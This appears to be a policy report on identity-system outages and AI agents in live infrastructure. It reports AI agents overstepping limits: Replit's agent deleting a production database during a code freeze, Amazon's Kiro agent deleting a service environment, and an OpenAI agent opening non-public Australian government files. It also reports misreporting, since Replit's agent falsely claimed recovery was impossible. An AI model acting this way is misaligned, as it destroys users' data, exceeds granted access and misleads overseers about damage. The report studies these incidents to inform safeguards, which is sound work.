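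Microsoft did not explain in its notice why cancelling a token raised an alert about a leaked password. According to the company's current documentation, Entra raises this alert only after a stolen password matches a user's current one. The token cancellations involved no such match, so the false alerts presumably reached the risk score by some other route. The score still rose to high, as it would have for a real leak.

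In both failures, most of the software worked as designed. Google's quota system cut the quota of a service that appeared to be using none of it, the database stopped writing when its quota ran out, and the User ID Service rejected outdated data. Microsoft's Entra raised the risk level of users with leaked-password alerts, and customers' policies blocked high-risk users. Engineers could have tested each component separately and found no fault. The errors were in the usage figure and the alerts, which no later component checked against independent evidence.

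An AI agent might have done better than Google's fixed rule by checking sign-in traffic before accepting a reported usage of zero, or it might have accepted the zero and cut the quota just as quickly. An agency that wants such readings checked against a second source would be wiser to require the check in ordinary code, which runs every time.

### Sign-in at federal agencies

Millions of federal employees sign in with a PIV card, a smart card with a chip and a PIN. The card makes a stolen password much less useful, but it only proves who the employee is. The identity system still has to look up the account, check that nobody has cancelled the card and apply the access policy. A failure like Google's would lock out people whose cards work.

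The usual remedy for a leaked password is to choose a new one, but some of these employees who receive a false alert never use a password. Microsoft has a control in preview, also available in its US government cloud, that chooses the remedy based on how the user signs in. For some kinds of alert, it ends passwordless users' sessions and asks them to sign in again.

People often sign in to federal services through Login.gov, a General Services Administration system that gives them one account for many agencies. If Login.gov failed, people could lose access to unrelated services at once, while each agency's own servers still appeared to work normally. Demand would be highest just after a disaster. Telephone lines and local offices could handle some of the demand, but probably not all of it.

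ATARC's *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency*, a white paper from a group of government and industry technologists, warns that agencies on shared cloud software depend on controls that only the supplier manages. The Entra case only partly supports this. Customers could not stop Microsoft from raising false alerts, but they had chosen how their policies would treat a high-risk user.

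Agencies can also reduce some errors in risk scoring. EntraDiff (2025) summarises Microsoft guidance that Entra may raise more false alarms if it has no list of an organisation's known locations. An agency that opens a temporary command post could add its network to the list before staff arrive. Entra also has a second model that reviews sign-ins afterwards with more data and can withdraw a risk rating. That helps with isolated errors, but an employee may already have lost access when they needed it during the emergency.

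Google's engineers took 25 minutes to find a single wrong number. An AI risk score combines hundreds of signals, so a bad score may not be traceable to one error. Staff who cannot find the cause quickly need a way to switch off the automatic block while they look.

### Accounts for software

Programs as well as people sign in to federal identity systems, using service accounts and API keys, which are passwords for software. Austin Clark, a security architect at the Transportation Department, warned of rapid growth in these "non-human identities" as agencies adopt AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Cyber Leaders Grapple With Growing Nonhuman Identity Risks*. He wants agencies to automate how they register, renew and revoke them. Automation is probably unavoidable at this scale, but a mistaken revocation could then disable many agents at once without a person there to notice.

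In Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents*, Jim St. Clair and Adam McBride, who work on federal identity standards, report their task group's calculation that 1,000 agents could generate about 7.4 million sign-ins a day, 148 times as many as 1,000 people. That is one sign-in per agent every 12 seconds, or 86 a second in total. The calculation assumes that agents work at machine speed, and real agents may sign in much less often. If the identity system failed and each agent retried once a second, the load would rise to 1,000 attempts a second, about 12 times normal, while engineers were trying to restart it.

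St. Clair and McBride object to giving agents ordinary service accounts, which often have broad access and passwords that rarely change. They recommend permissions limited to a specific task and credentials that expire within minutes. Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do, but they make agents more dependent on the identity system. If credentials last for a time L and renewals are spread evenly, an outage of length T cuts off a share T/L of agents, up to a maximum of 1. A 47-minute outage would cut off every agent with a ten-minute credential, 78% of those with one-hour credentials and about 10% of those with eight-hour ones.

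Credentials that last longer help only if other services can check them without contacting the identity system. In Google's outage, services generally could not do this, because Google could not verify requests from people already signed in.

### A hypothetical lockout during a hurricane

In a hypothetical case, a hurricane is eight hours from landfall, and 60 people are working in a county's emergency operations centre, where officials coordinate evacuations and shelters. At 02:00 the county's sign-in supplier cancels a batch of tokens and mistakenly reports leaked passwords for 40 of the 60. The county's policy blocks high-risk users, so those 40 people lose email, the shelter list and the evacuation map, though the radios still work.

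Two technicians can each clear one account every ten minutes, including a call to confirm the user's identity, so they finish at 05:20. The average wait is 105 minutes, and the centre loses 70 hours of staff time. If the technicians are among the 40, they cannot start clearing accounts.

Now suppose that an administrator spends 45 minutes fetching an emergency account from a safe and another five exempting the centre's staff from the policy. Everyone can sign in again by 02:50, and the centre loses about 33 hours of staff time. That is less than half of what it loses with 40 separate repairs, even with the trip to the safe.

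The group exemption is dangerous if some of the alerts are real. Forty alerts in the same minute, with no suspicious sign-ins, suggest a supplier's mistake, but a thief who had copied the county's password database could produce the same pattern. If every account also requires a smart card, the thief can't get in with passwords alone, so the administrator can accept the risk more easily.

A policy that blocked five accounts and then required a person's approval to block more could have prevented most of the damage, because 55 people would have kept working. A policy that required a new password could have restored access in five minutes, unless it sent confirmation codes by text message and the storm had already brought down the mobile network.

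### Break-glass accounts

The account in the safe is a break-glass account, which Microsoft calls an emergency access account. An organisation uses it when no normal administrator can sign in. Microsoft recommends at least two, each with the highest administrator rights permanently assigned and active. They should use a different sign-in method from the other administrators' accounts, such as a physical security key, so that one failure does not disable every administrator account. Staff should keep the keys in fireproof safes in separate places and test the accounts at least every 90 days. For an agency on the coast, at least one of those safes should be outside the evacuation zone.

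Microsoft also advises customers to exempt these accounts from any access policy that could block them, including its own recommended policies on user risk. If a mistake in a policy locks everyone else out, administrators can use the exempt account to get back in. The exemption is also the main security risk. Office 365 IT Pros' *Exclude Breakglass Accounts from Conditional Access Policies with PowerShell* (2023) points out that access policies never apply to a break-glass account. A thief who obtained the key and its PIN would face no check on location, device or risk score, and could change every other account in the organisation. If several people share the account, investigators may also struggle to prove who used it.

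Organisations can reduce this risk with an alert on every use, a dedicated secure computer and a review afterwards. They also have to protect the break-glass account from their own security software, because the account is idle for months and then used with full powers, perhaps in the middle of the night, as a stolen administrator account might be. Microsoft warns against letting automatic clean-up remove the credentials for lack of use. An AI agent with permission to revoke access could make the same mistake, so the agency should exempt these accounts through a setting that the agent can't change.

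A break-glass account would have let an administrator back in after the false alerts of April 2025. It would have helped little in an outage like Google's, because it depends on the same identity system as every other account. Microsoft also suggests preparing backup access policies in case part of sign-in fails, such as the service that sends codes to phones. A backup policy might let selected staff into essential applications without a code, but only from trusted computers on the office network. Attackers may try stolen passwords while the weaker rules are in force, so administrators need to record each change, reverse it afterwards and cancel the tokens issued in the meantime. If the whole identity system is down, staff need accounts that work on the local machine, or paper copies of the shelter list and the evacuation map.

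## AI agents and models in live computer systems

AI was involved in at least four failures in live computer systems between July 2025 and June 2026. An AI agent deleted a live database at Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, and another agent reportedly deleted part of a live service at Amazon. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, a bad data file for an AI model crashed the software that used it. This failure did by far the most damage of the four, although the model had made no wrong prediction. In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government health portal, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government.

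### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. They pass on requests, block attacks and estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot, which is a program that visits sites automatically. A machine-learning model produces this estimate, called the bot score. Customers can write rules that block requests based on their scores, much as Entra's customers do with risk scores.

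The model bases its score on features, which are individual traits of a request. A feature file lists these features for the software that runs the model. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions. The program that built the feature file queried the database for a table's columns and made a feature from each one. The database listed the table under two names, a general one and one for where the data was stored, and the program had access only to the columns under the first. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to the second as well, to control permissions more finely and stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The program's query did not specify a name, so it now returned duplicate columns.

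To run faster, the software reserved memory for features in advance, with a limit of 200. Cloudflare normally used about 60. The company describes the bad file as double the normal size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. The software detected that the file was too big and returned an error, which the rest of the code was not written to handle. The whole program crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw an error page.

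The new version of Cloudflare's traffic software failed, but some customers were still on the old version, which kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who did not use it noticed nothing. The zeros looked like the model's predictions, but a bad file had caused them. Google's quota system had also acted on a false zero in 2020.

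Cloudflare was applying the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. The feature file came out good or bad depending on which part answered the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the engineers at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

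The staged rollout therefore did not contain the mistake and made it harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions, but each file it produced went to the whole network within minutes. A staged rollout limits a change's reach only if the results of the change also go out in stages. Cloudflare could have sent each feature file to a few machines five minutes before the rest, which would have delayed its response to new bots by five minutes. The software could also have kept the previous file whenever a new one failed to load.

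Customers' sites began returning errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Engineers spent the next hour and a half on a storage service that was failing because of the crash. At 13:05 they made that service and Cloudflare's sign-in product bypass the new software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, saw failures from about 11:30 and found that they came from Cloudflare's servers rather than network connections. This supports Cloudflare's account of the symptoms, but an outside monitor could not check what happened in the database.

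After the engineers stopped the bad files, they replaced them in six minutes because they could still reach their own machines. CrowdStrike's recovery took days because technicians had to visit many of the crashed computers.

The crash also blocked sign-ins. Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings, uses a Cloudflare product on its login page to check that a visitor is human. That product failed too, so most customers who were not already logged in could not reach settings that might have helped them, such as the rule that blocked bots. Cloudflare Access, which organisations use to control sign-in to their internal applications, rejected most new sign-ins but did not interrupt existing sessions. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.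 Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers and to add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere. It also planned to limit its error reporting, which had used so much processor time during the crash that it slowed the traffic still getting through.

A more accurate model would not have helped. An agency that buys an AI detector also depends on the database, file format and delivery system behind it, and a supplier's accuracy figures do not cover these. The agency needs to know whether its traffic still gets through when the detector cannot run.

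### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. On 18 July 2025 he wrote that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds an application's live data. He called this "unacceptable" in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

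According to Masad, the agent was working in the development environment, where programmers build and test changes. It should not have been able to access live data from there, but Replit did not yet automatically separate development from live data. The freeze was an instruction, which an AI model may fail to follow. If the agent had lacked permission to delete production data, the database would have rejected the command regardless of how the model interpreted the freeze.

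The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked. The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback function that included "any database changes". Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known its recovery options.

The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed it. In a county emergency centre, a manager who believed such an answer might have staff spend all night re-entering a shelter list by hand when a good backup was available. After an agent makes a mistake, people should check the backups themselves, because the agent's description of the damage comes from the same model that caused it.

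Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and developed a mode in which users can plan changes with the agent without giving it access to live code. Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat because it works even when the model misunderstands its instructions.

Press accounts of the case rely mainly on posts by Lemkin and Masad, so they provide much thinner evidence than Cloudflare's minute-by-minute account. They show what the agent did but not why it ran the command. A single deletion also isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many code freezes Replit's agent followed.

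### Amazon, December 2025

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had lost one service for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Amazon disputes that the outage was an AI failure.

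Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Both accounts describe an agent with more access than it should have had. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved, though it calls this a "coincidence". AWS employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

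The accounts conflict more sharply over a second incident. Three employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the Q Developer incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements can be true if the second incident happened outside AWS, but Amazon did not say where it occurred.

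The December outage could have been both "user error" and "AI error." Based on the Financial Times' account, it had at least three causes: the engineer's access allowed the deletion, the agent chose to delete, and nobody else had to approve the change. If any one of these had been different, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up.

Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but an ordinary tool does so only when a person or script tells it to, whereas Kiro reportedly initiated the deletion itself. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the error rates needed to check this.

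A simple calculation shows why the argument over blame is hard to settle. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 changes, one in 1,000 of them is destructive, and the access controls wrongly allow one in ten of the destructive ones. The expected number of destructive changes that go through is

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1.

Making either the agent or the access controls ten times more reliable reduces this to 0.1, so there is no reason in these numbers to call one of them the real cause. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If the number of changes doubles as use grows and both error rates stay the same, the number of outages doubles too.

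It still makes practical sense to fix the access controls first, because an engineer can see from a list of permissions what an agent is able to delete, but cannot look up what the model will actually delete. Amazon took roughly this approach when it required peer review for access to production systems and gave staff more training. Those measures were sensible, but they are not evidence that the AI's decision was sound.

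Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times reported what the engineer had asked Kiro to do, so it is unclear whether the agent was following an instruction to rebuild the environment or showed very poor judgement by deleting everything to fix a small fault. Amazon has not published its internal post-mortem, which may well answer this. The company sells Kiro and has an obvious interest in blaming the user. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of the company's push to use AI, so their accounts may lean the other way.

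A similar dispute followed in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was removed before staff were due to meet to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that its cause was a user error that Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. The public evidence does not show whether the reference was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

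If a company files every outage that involves a permissions mistake under "user error", its records will show hardly any AI errors, because an agent can rarely do serious damage without excessive permissions. Incident reports would be more useful if they listed separately who or what chose the action, who granted the access and who approved the change.

### Services Australia, June 2026

The agents at Replit and Amazon damaged systems that their own users had connected them to, but an incident in Australia affected an agency that had no connection with the agent involved. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, the agent turned to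 a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the network, and later described the hack as minor.

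The delay was more serious than the damage. Emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November allow a fairly exact timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
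| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The news becomes public in Australia | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the access only in a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs, then took another 29 days to notify the agency. It emailed the notice to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Defence Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

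Services Australia had not noticed the access either. Albanese said investigators would look at why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about 10 hours, compared with about two and a half years in the past. At that speed, checking an inbox for warnings once a day is too slow, whoever sends them.

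OpenAI said that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The error therefore differs from those at Replit and, reportedly, Amazon, where the agents broke something. The agent in Australia may have been making good progress on its research question, and a test that scored only its final answer could have counted the run as a success.

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, listed in its annual report the unintended actions of AI agents among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. An agency can't deal with this threat through its rules for buying and using AI, because the AI agent belongs to someone else. The agency has to protect and monitor its public websites as it would against a human intruder.

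The government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 recommendations, but did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review does not itself make such reporting mandatory. The government also announced a regulator that could test AI models and impose penalties, and it expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Officials will consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent such incidents.

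OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. He said OpenAI had added monitoring so staff could stop a training run if a model misused the internet. The inquiry wanted to go further and place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

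A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of documenting the incident on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by day 57 instead of day 83, but the 54 days before OpenAI documented it would not have changed. Kwon's monitoring is meant to shorten that longer delay, and so are the proposed experts, if they can see the runs as they happen.

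The police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no existing law, but no court has ruled on this.

### How reliable agents are at this kind of work

Four incidents can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks they completed without trouble. Benchmarks can provide a failure rate because they give many agents the same set of tasks. One of the first for this kind of work was ITBench, which researchers at IBM and elsewhere introduced in February 2025. They asked agents to find and repair faults placed in test systems, and to complete tasks in areas such as security compliance. In the first published results, agents resolved 13.8% of the faults and completed 25.2% of the compliance tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor estimate of what agents can do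 now.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tests models on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at an 80% success rate. METR gave only a lower bound for the 50% figure because its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

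An emergency service needs a much higher success rate than 80%. One way to estimate the horizon at such a rate is to assume that the chance of failure per unit of task time is constant, as it is for the decay of a radioactive atom. Each additional 16 hours of work then halves the chance of success. For a task of t hours, the probability of success is

S = 2^(−t/16), so t = 16 × log₂(1/S).

This gives 16 hours at S = 0.5, about 14 minutes at 99%, and about 83 seconds at 99.9%. Under this assumption, a model that can do two days of skilled work half the time would be 99.9% reliable only on jobs that take a person less than a minute and a half.

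This is an illustration, not a measurement. The formula does not fit METR's own data, since it predicts a horizon of 5.2 hours at 80% and METR measured about 3. Fitting the half-life to the measured 80% figure instead gives 9.3 hours, which lowers the horizon at 99.9% to about 48 seconds. Even that may be too high. If a model misunderstands one task in 200, however short the task, it never reaches 99.9%, and no formula fitted to the 50% and 80% figures would show this.

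The estimate could also be too pessimistic for some work. METR's tasks are mainly software tasks and vary widely, while an agent in a network operations centre might do the same few jobs thousands of times. The centre's engineers could test those jobs heavily and stop giving the agent the ones it gets wrong. But a programmer can usually run the code again after a mistake, while an agent that deletes a live database or cuts off a dispatcher may not get a second attempt.

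If an agent handled 10,000 jobs a day that would each take a person two minutes, it would fail about 14 times a day with a half-life of 16 hours and about 25 times with a half-life of 9.3 hours. Most of these failures might be harmless, as when the agent cannot find a fault and leaves it for a technician. Such a failure lowers METR's success rate as much as one in which the agent deletes the environment, so an operator would need to measure destructive failures separately.

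## Air traffic control: the ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held nearly all departing flights in the United States on the ground for more than four hours. A contractor's technician had installed a new device at a remote radio site in Arkansas, and a flood of messages then disrupted the network that carries radio and radar signals to air traffic controllers. Officials found no sign that AI played any part, and the technician made the change by hand. But an AI agent configuring equipment on the same network could make a mistake that spreads just as far.

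### The network behind the radios

Controllers at 22 en route centres direct aircraft flying at high altitude. They need radio and radar signals carried from distant sites over a telecommunications network. The contractor L3Harris owns this network and has operated it since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

Older parts of the network use time-division multiplexing, a telephone technique that gives each signal a regular time slot on a line. Newer parts split data into packets and send them as capacity allows. L3Harris has been moving sites from copper lines to fibre. It had little choice at El Dorado, Arkansas, because the telephone company was retiring the copper line, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

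Old and new equipment have to work together until the move is complete. At El Dorado, L3Harris was installing a Juniper device, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that translates between them. WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* reported that, according to officials, the same kind of device had been installed in the network 68 times before without trouble.

### The second attempt at El Dorado

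FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician first tried to install the device on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and had trouble again. A fault in the main fibre line, which no one had noticed, kept the device from configuring itself properly. According to Bedford, the technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of signals spread into the network over a backup copper line.

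The backup line at El Dorado was meant to keep the site connected if the main line failed, but it also let the flood spread beyond the site. If the faulty fibre had been the only connection, the site's radios might have gone silent while the rest of the country operated normally.

Duffy told senators that the device's configuration had created a "loop of data". This is a well-known hazard in computer networks. A device broadcasts a message by sending a copy to each of its neighbours. If more than one route connects the devices, copies can come back, and the devices send them out again. If the number of copies doubles on each pass, one message becomes 1,024 after ten passes. In the cascade formula, R is then 2, and the flood grows until the lines or the devices reach their limit. L3Harris's public statement describes a flood but not a loop, so the exact path of the messages remains unclear.

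The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, which is not much for modern equipment. Duffy said the newer routers kept working while Cisco equipment from about 2001 became unstable (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*).

Intermittent signal problems began at about 15:30 Eastern Time and affected both primary and backup lines. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 15:54 and lifted it at 20:15, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). By then the problems had affected 17 of the 22 en route centres and several of the facilities that handle aircraft near airports.

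Engineers traced the excess traffic to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. When the company blocked traffic from both sites, the network stabilized.

Amarillo was presumably one of the 68 installations that officials described as trouble-free. Its device's three weeks of normal operation showed only that nothing had yet triggered the fault, much as CrowdStrike's sensor had run for months before a rule used its 21st field. Officials have not explained why Amarillo began sending messages on the same afternoon as El Dorado.

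### What kept working

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed available despite the network failure, and the FAA allowed critical life-saving, law enforcement and military flights to continue, MeriTalk reported.

Controllers and pilots also have fallbacks for lost radio contact. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) describes backup transmitters and receivers at the control centres, and the FAA says switching to them seldom takes more than 60 seconds. Pilots can try other frequencies. These measures suit the loss of one frequency at one centre, but they are less reassuring when signals flicker at 17 centres, because the backups may be unstable too.

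The FAA ordered the ground stop 24 minutes after the trouble began, long before it knew the cause. A collision would have been far worse than an unnecessary stop, so even a small chance of losing contact with many aircraft justified holding the rest on the ground. Keeping flights at the gate also left controllers with fewer aircraft to manage over unreliable radios.

Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day. Major airlines accounted for 9,082 of them. The FAA cautions that some of these cancellations had other causes, and it has not published a separate figure for those caused by the ground stop. Aircraft and crews ended the day in the wrong cities, so the disruption lasted much longer than the stop. Travel Noire (2026), citing Reuters, reported more than 18,000 cancellations and more than 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

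### Who made the mistake

The FAA, L3Harris and HPE agree that messages flooded the network, but each describes the cause differently.

L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The company did not identify either type or mention a mistake by its technician.

HPE replied that its device had worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). It also said the device was not a router. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reported that HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, argued that L3Harris did not need the multicast feature it had enabled, which sends one message to many recipients. An unnamed source told Burke that the broadcasting feature should have been off because the device was connected to 20-year-old routers.

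Duffy blamed L3Harris. He told senators on 2 December that "this was our vendor's error" and that the device itself was sound. The day before, Bedford had described a bad installation and a bad configuration, but said they had exposed a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined. The three were plausibly the fibre fault, the forced configuration and the old equipment elsewhere in the network.

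Most of these accounts can be true together. A feature that is harmless among modern devices may overwhelm old ones, and an engineer could call this either an incompatibility or a bad configuration. The choice of words affects who pays, and all three parties had reason to describe the failure as they did. L3Harris has a large contract to protect, HPE wants to sell more devices, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

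Bedford's version is the most detailed and fits the known timeline, but it is uncertain what the technician saw on his screen when he decided to continue. Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview him, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Officials described the technician as an experienced Air Force veteran who had done the same work many times, so hiring more skilled installers would probably not be enough to prevent a repeat.

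He may also have had no way to see the damage. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reported that Duffy told the Senate L3Harris's technicians at the site lacked adequate equipment to monitor for problems. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If its task was to get the device running and it could see only the device, it would count the installation as a success while controllers hundreds of miles away were losing radar.

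### Why the FAA thought the work was safe

The technician was working on a busy Friday afternoon. The FAA has this kind of work done at night at large facilities such as Newark or Atlanta, but it allowed it during the day at remote sites because it considered the risk very low. Duffy said his department had expected work at El Dorado to have little or no effect on national airspace.

That judgement was based on the site's importance to air traffic, when it should have been based on how many systems the new device could send messages to. An agency would repeat the error if it let an AI agent work unsupervised at "minor" sites that share a network with major ones.

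Duffy also defended the decision by saying that L3Harris and others had done such work thousands of times. That is true of moving lines from copper to fibre in general, but this particular device had been installed only 68 times before. Even if all 68 installations had been faultless, the rule used earlier for wrongful isolation puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per installation at 3 divided by 68, or about 4.4%. FedScoop reported that L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers to Juniper devices. At a 4.4% failure rate, about 160 of those conversions would go wrong. The true rate may be far lower, but 68 installations are too few to establish that.

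Although Duffy said a flood of this kind had never happened before, Bedford told the House committee that the FAA had suffered a similar outage in November 2010.

### Repairs and the open investigation

The FAA turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices soon after the ground stop. On 17 November it confirmed that it had also suspended new installations (Burke and Narcisi, 2026, *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers*). Turning off the function should prevent another such flood, provided nobody turns it on again when configuring a new device.

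The permanent repair is less certain. L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, but HPE said it did not make the router. Cisco did not answer when Burke asked whether it was supplying the change.

The FAA is also reconsidering when to do maintenance at remote sites. Working at night would put fewer passengers at risk but would not stop a flood of connection attempts. Limiting how many attempts each site can send would help more. L3Harris eventually contained the flood by blocking two sites, and an automatic limit could have done much the same within seconds. Engineers would have to set the limit carefully, because one that also blocked radio and radar data could cut off a healthy site.

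On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and to audit the FAA's own oversight. He acknowledged to Senator Tammy Duckworth that this oversight should have been better, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also said L3Harris had not handed over its network logs from 13 November. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had full access and began reading the logs at its headquarters the day after the failure. Both claims could be true if the officials could read the logs but not copy them.

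The dispute shows why an agency should settle its right to a contractor's records before a failure. Duffy said he could not get the logs because L3Harris owned them. With an AI agent, the agency would also need a record of the agent's instructions and each command it sent, and a supplier might well consider both its property.

Duffy wants an outside company to help monitor the network, and has named AT&T, Lumen and Verizon as candidates. His larger proposal is to replace the network. Old equipment became unstable on 13 November, which supports his case, but the flood began with new equipment during a replacement. Whatever Congress decides, the FAA will have to run old and new devices side by side for years, so it needs ways to contain such floods.

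### The deleted files of January 2023

The FAA had last stopped departures nationwide in January 2023. The NOTAM system, which notifies pilots and airports of current hazards, failed after contract workers accidentally deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). As in 2026, many people at first feared a cyberattack, but the cause turned out to be a contractor's mistake, and no AI was involved.

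The two mistakes need different protections. Deleting a file takes a single, recognisable command, which software can block or hold until a second person confirms it. Staff can also restore the file from a backup. The same protections would have helped at Replit, where an AI agent deleted a live database. At El Dorado, the technician was installing a device he was supposed to install, so a ban on destructive commands would not have stopped him. The FAA could have contained his mistake only by limiting what the device could do to the rest of the network, or by requiring a new review before anyone resumed the work that had failed in October.

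### What SMART does

Shortly before the ground stop, the FAA had begun to introduce SMART, an AI-enhanced tool made by Air Space Intelligence. People immediately suspected it of causing the problem. The company denied any connection, Duffy said SMART had played no role, and Bedford said there was no evidence of any AI-related issue. All three had an interest in saying so, but their statements fit how the network was repaired. It recovered when L3Harris blocked the two sites, which would be hard to explain if a planning tool had been causing the problem.

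SMART appears to help the FAA plan traffic rather than direct aircraft in flight. Bedford told a Senate committee about an effort, probably SMART, that deals with flight plans and scheduling practices "before a single flight leaves the ground". If he meant SMART, a wrong output would first affect delays and controllers' workload.

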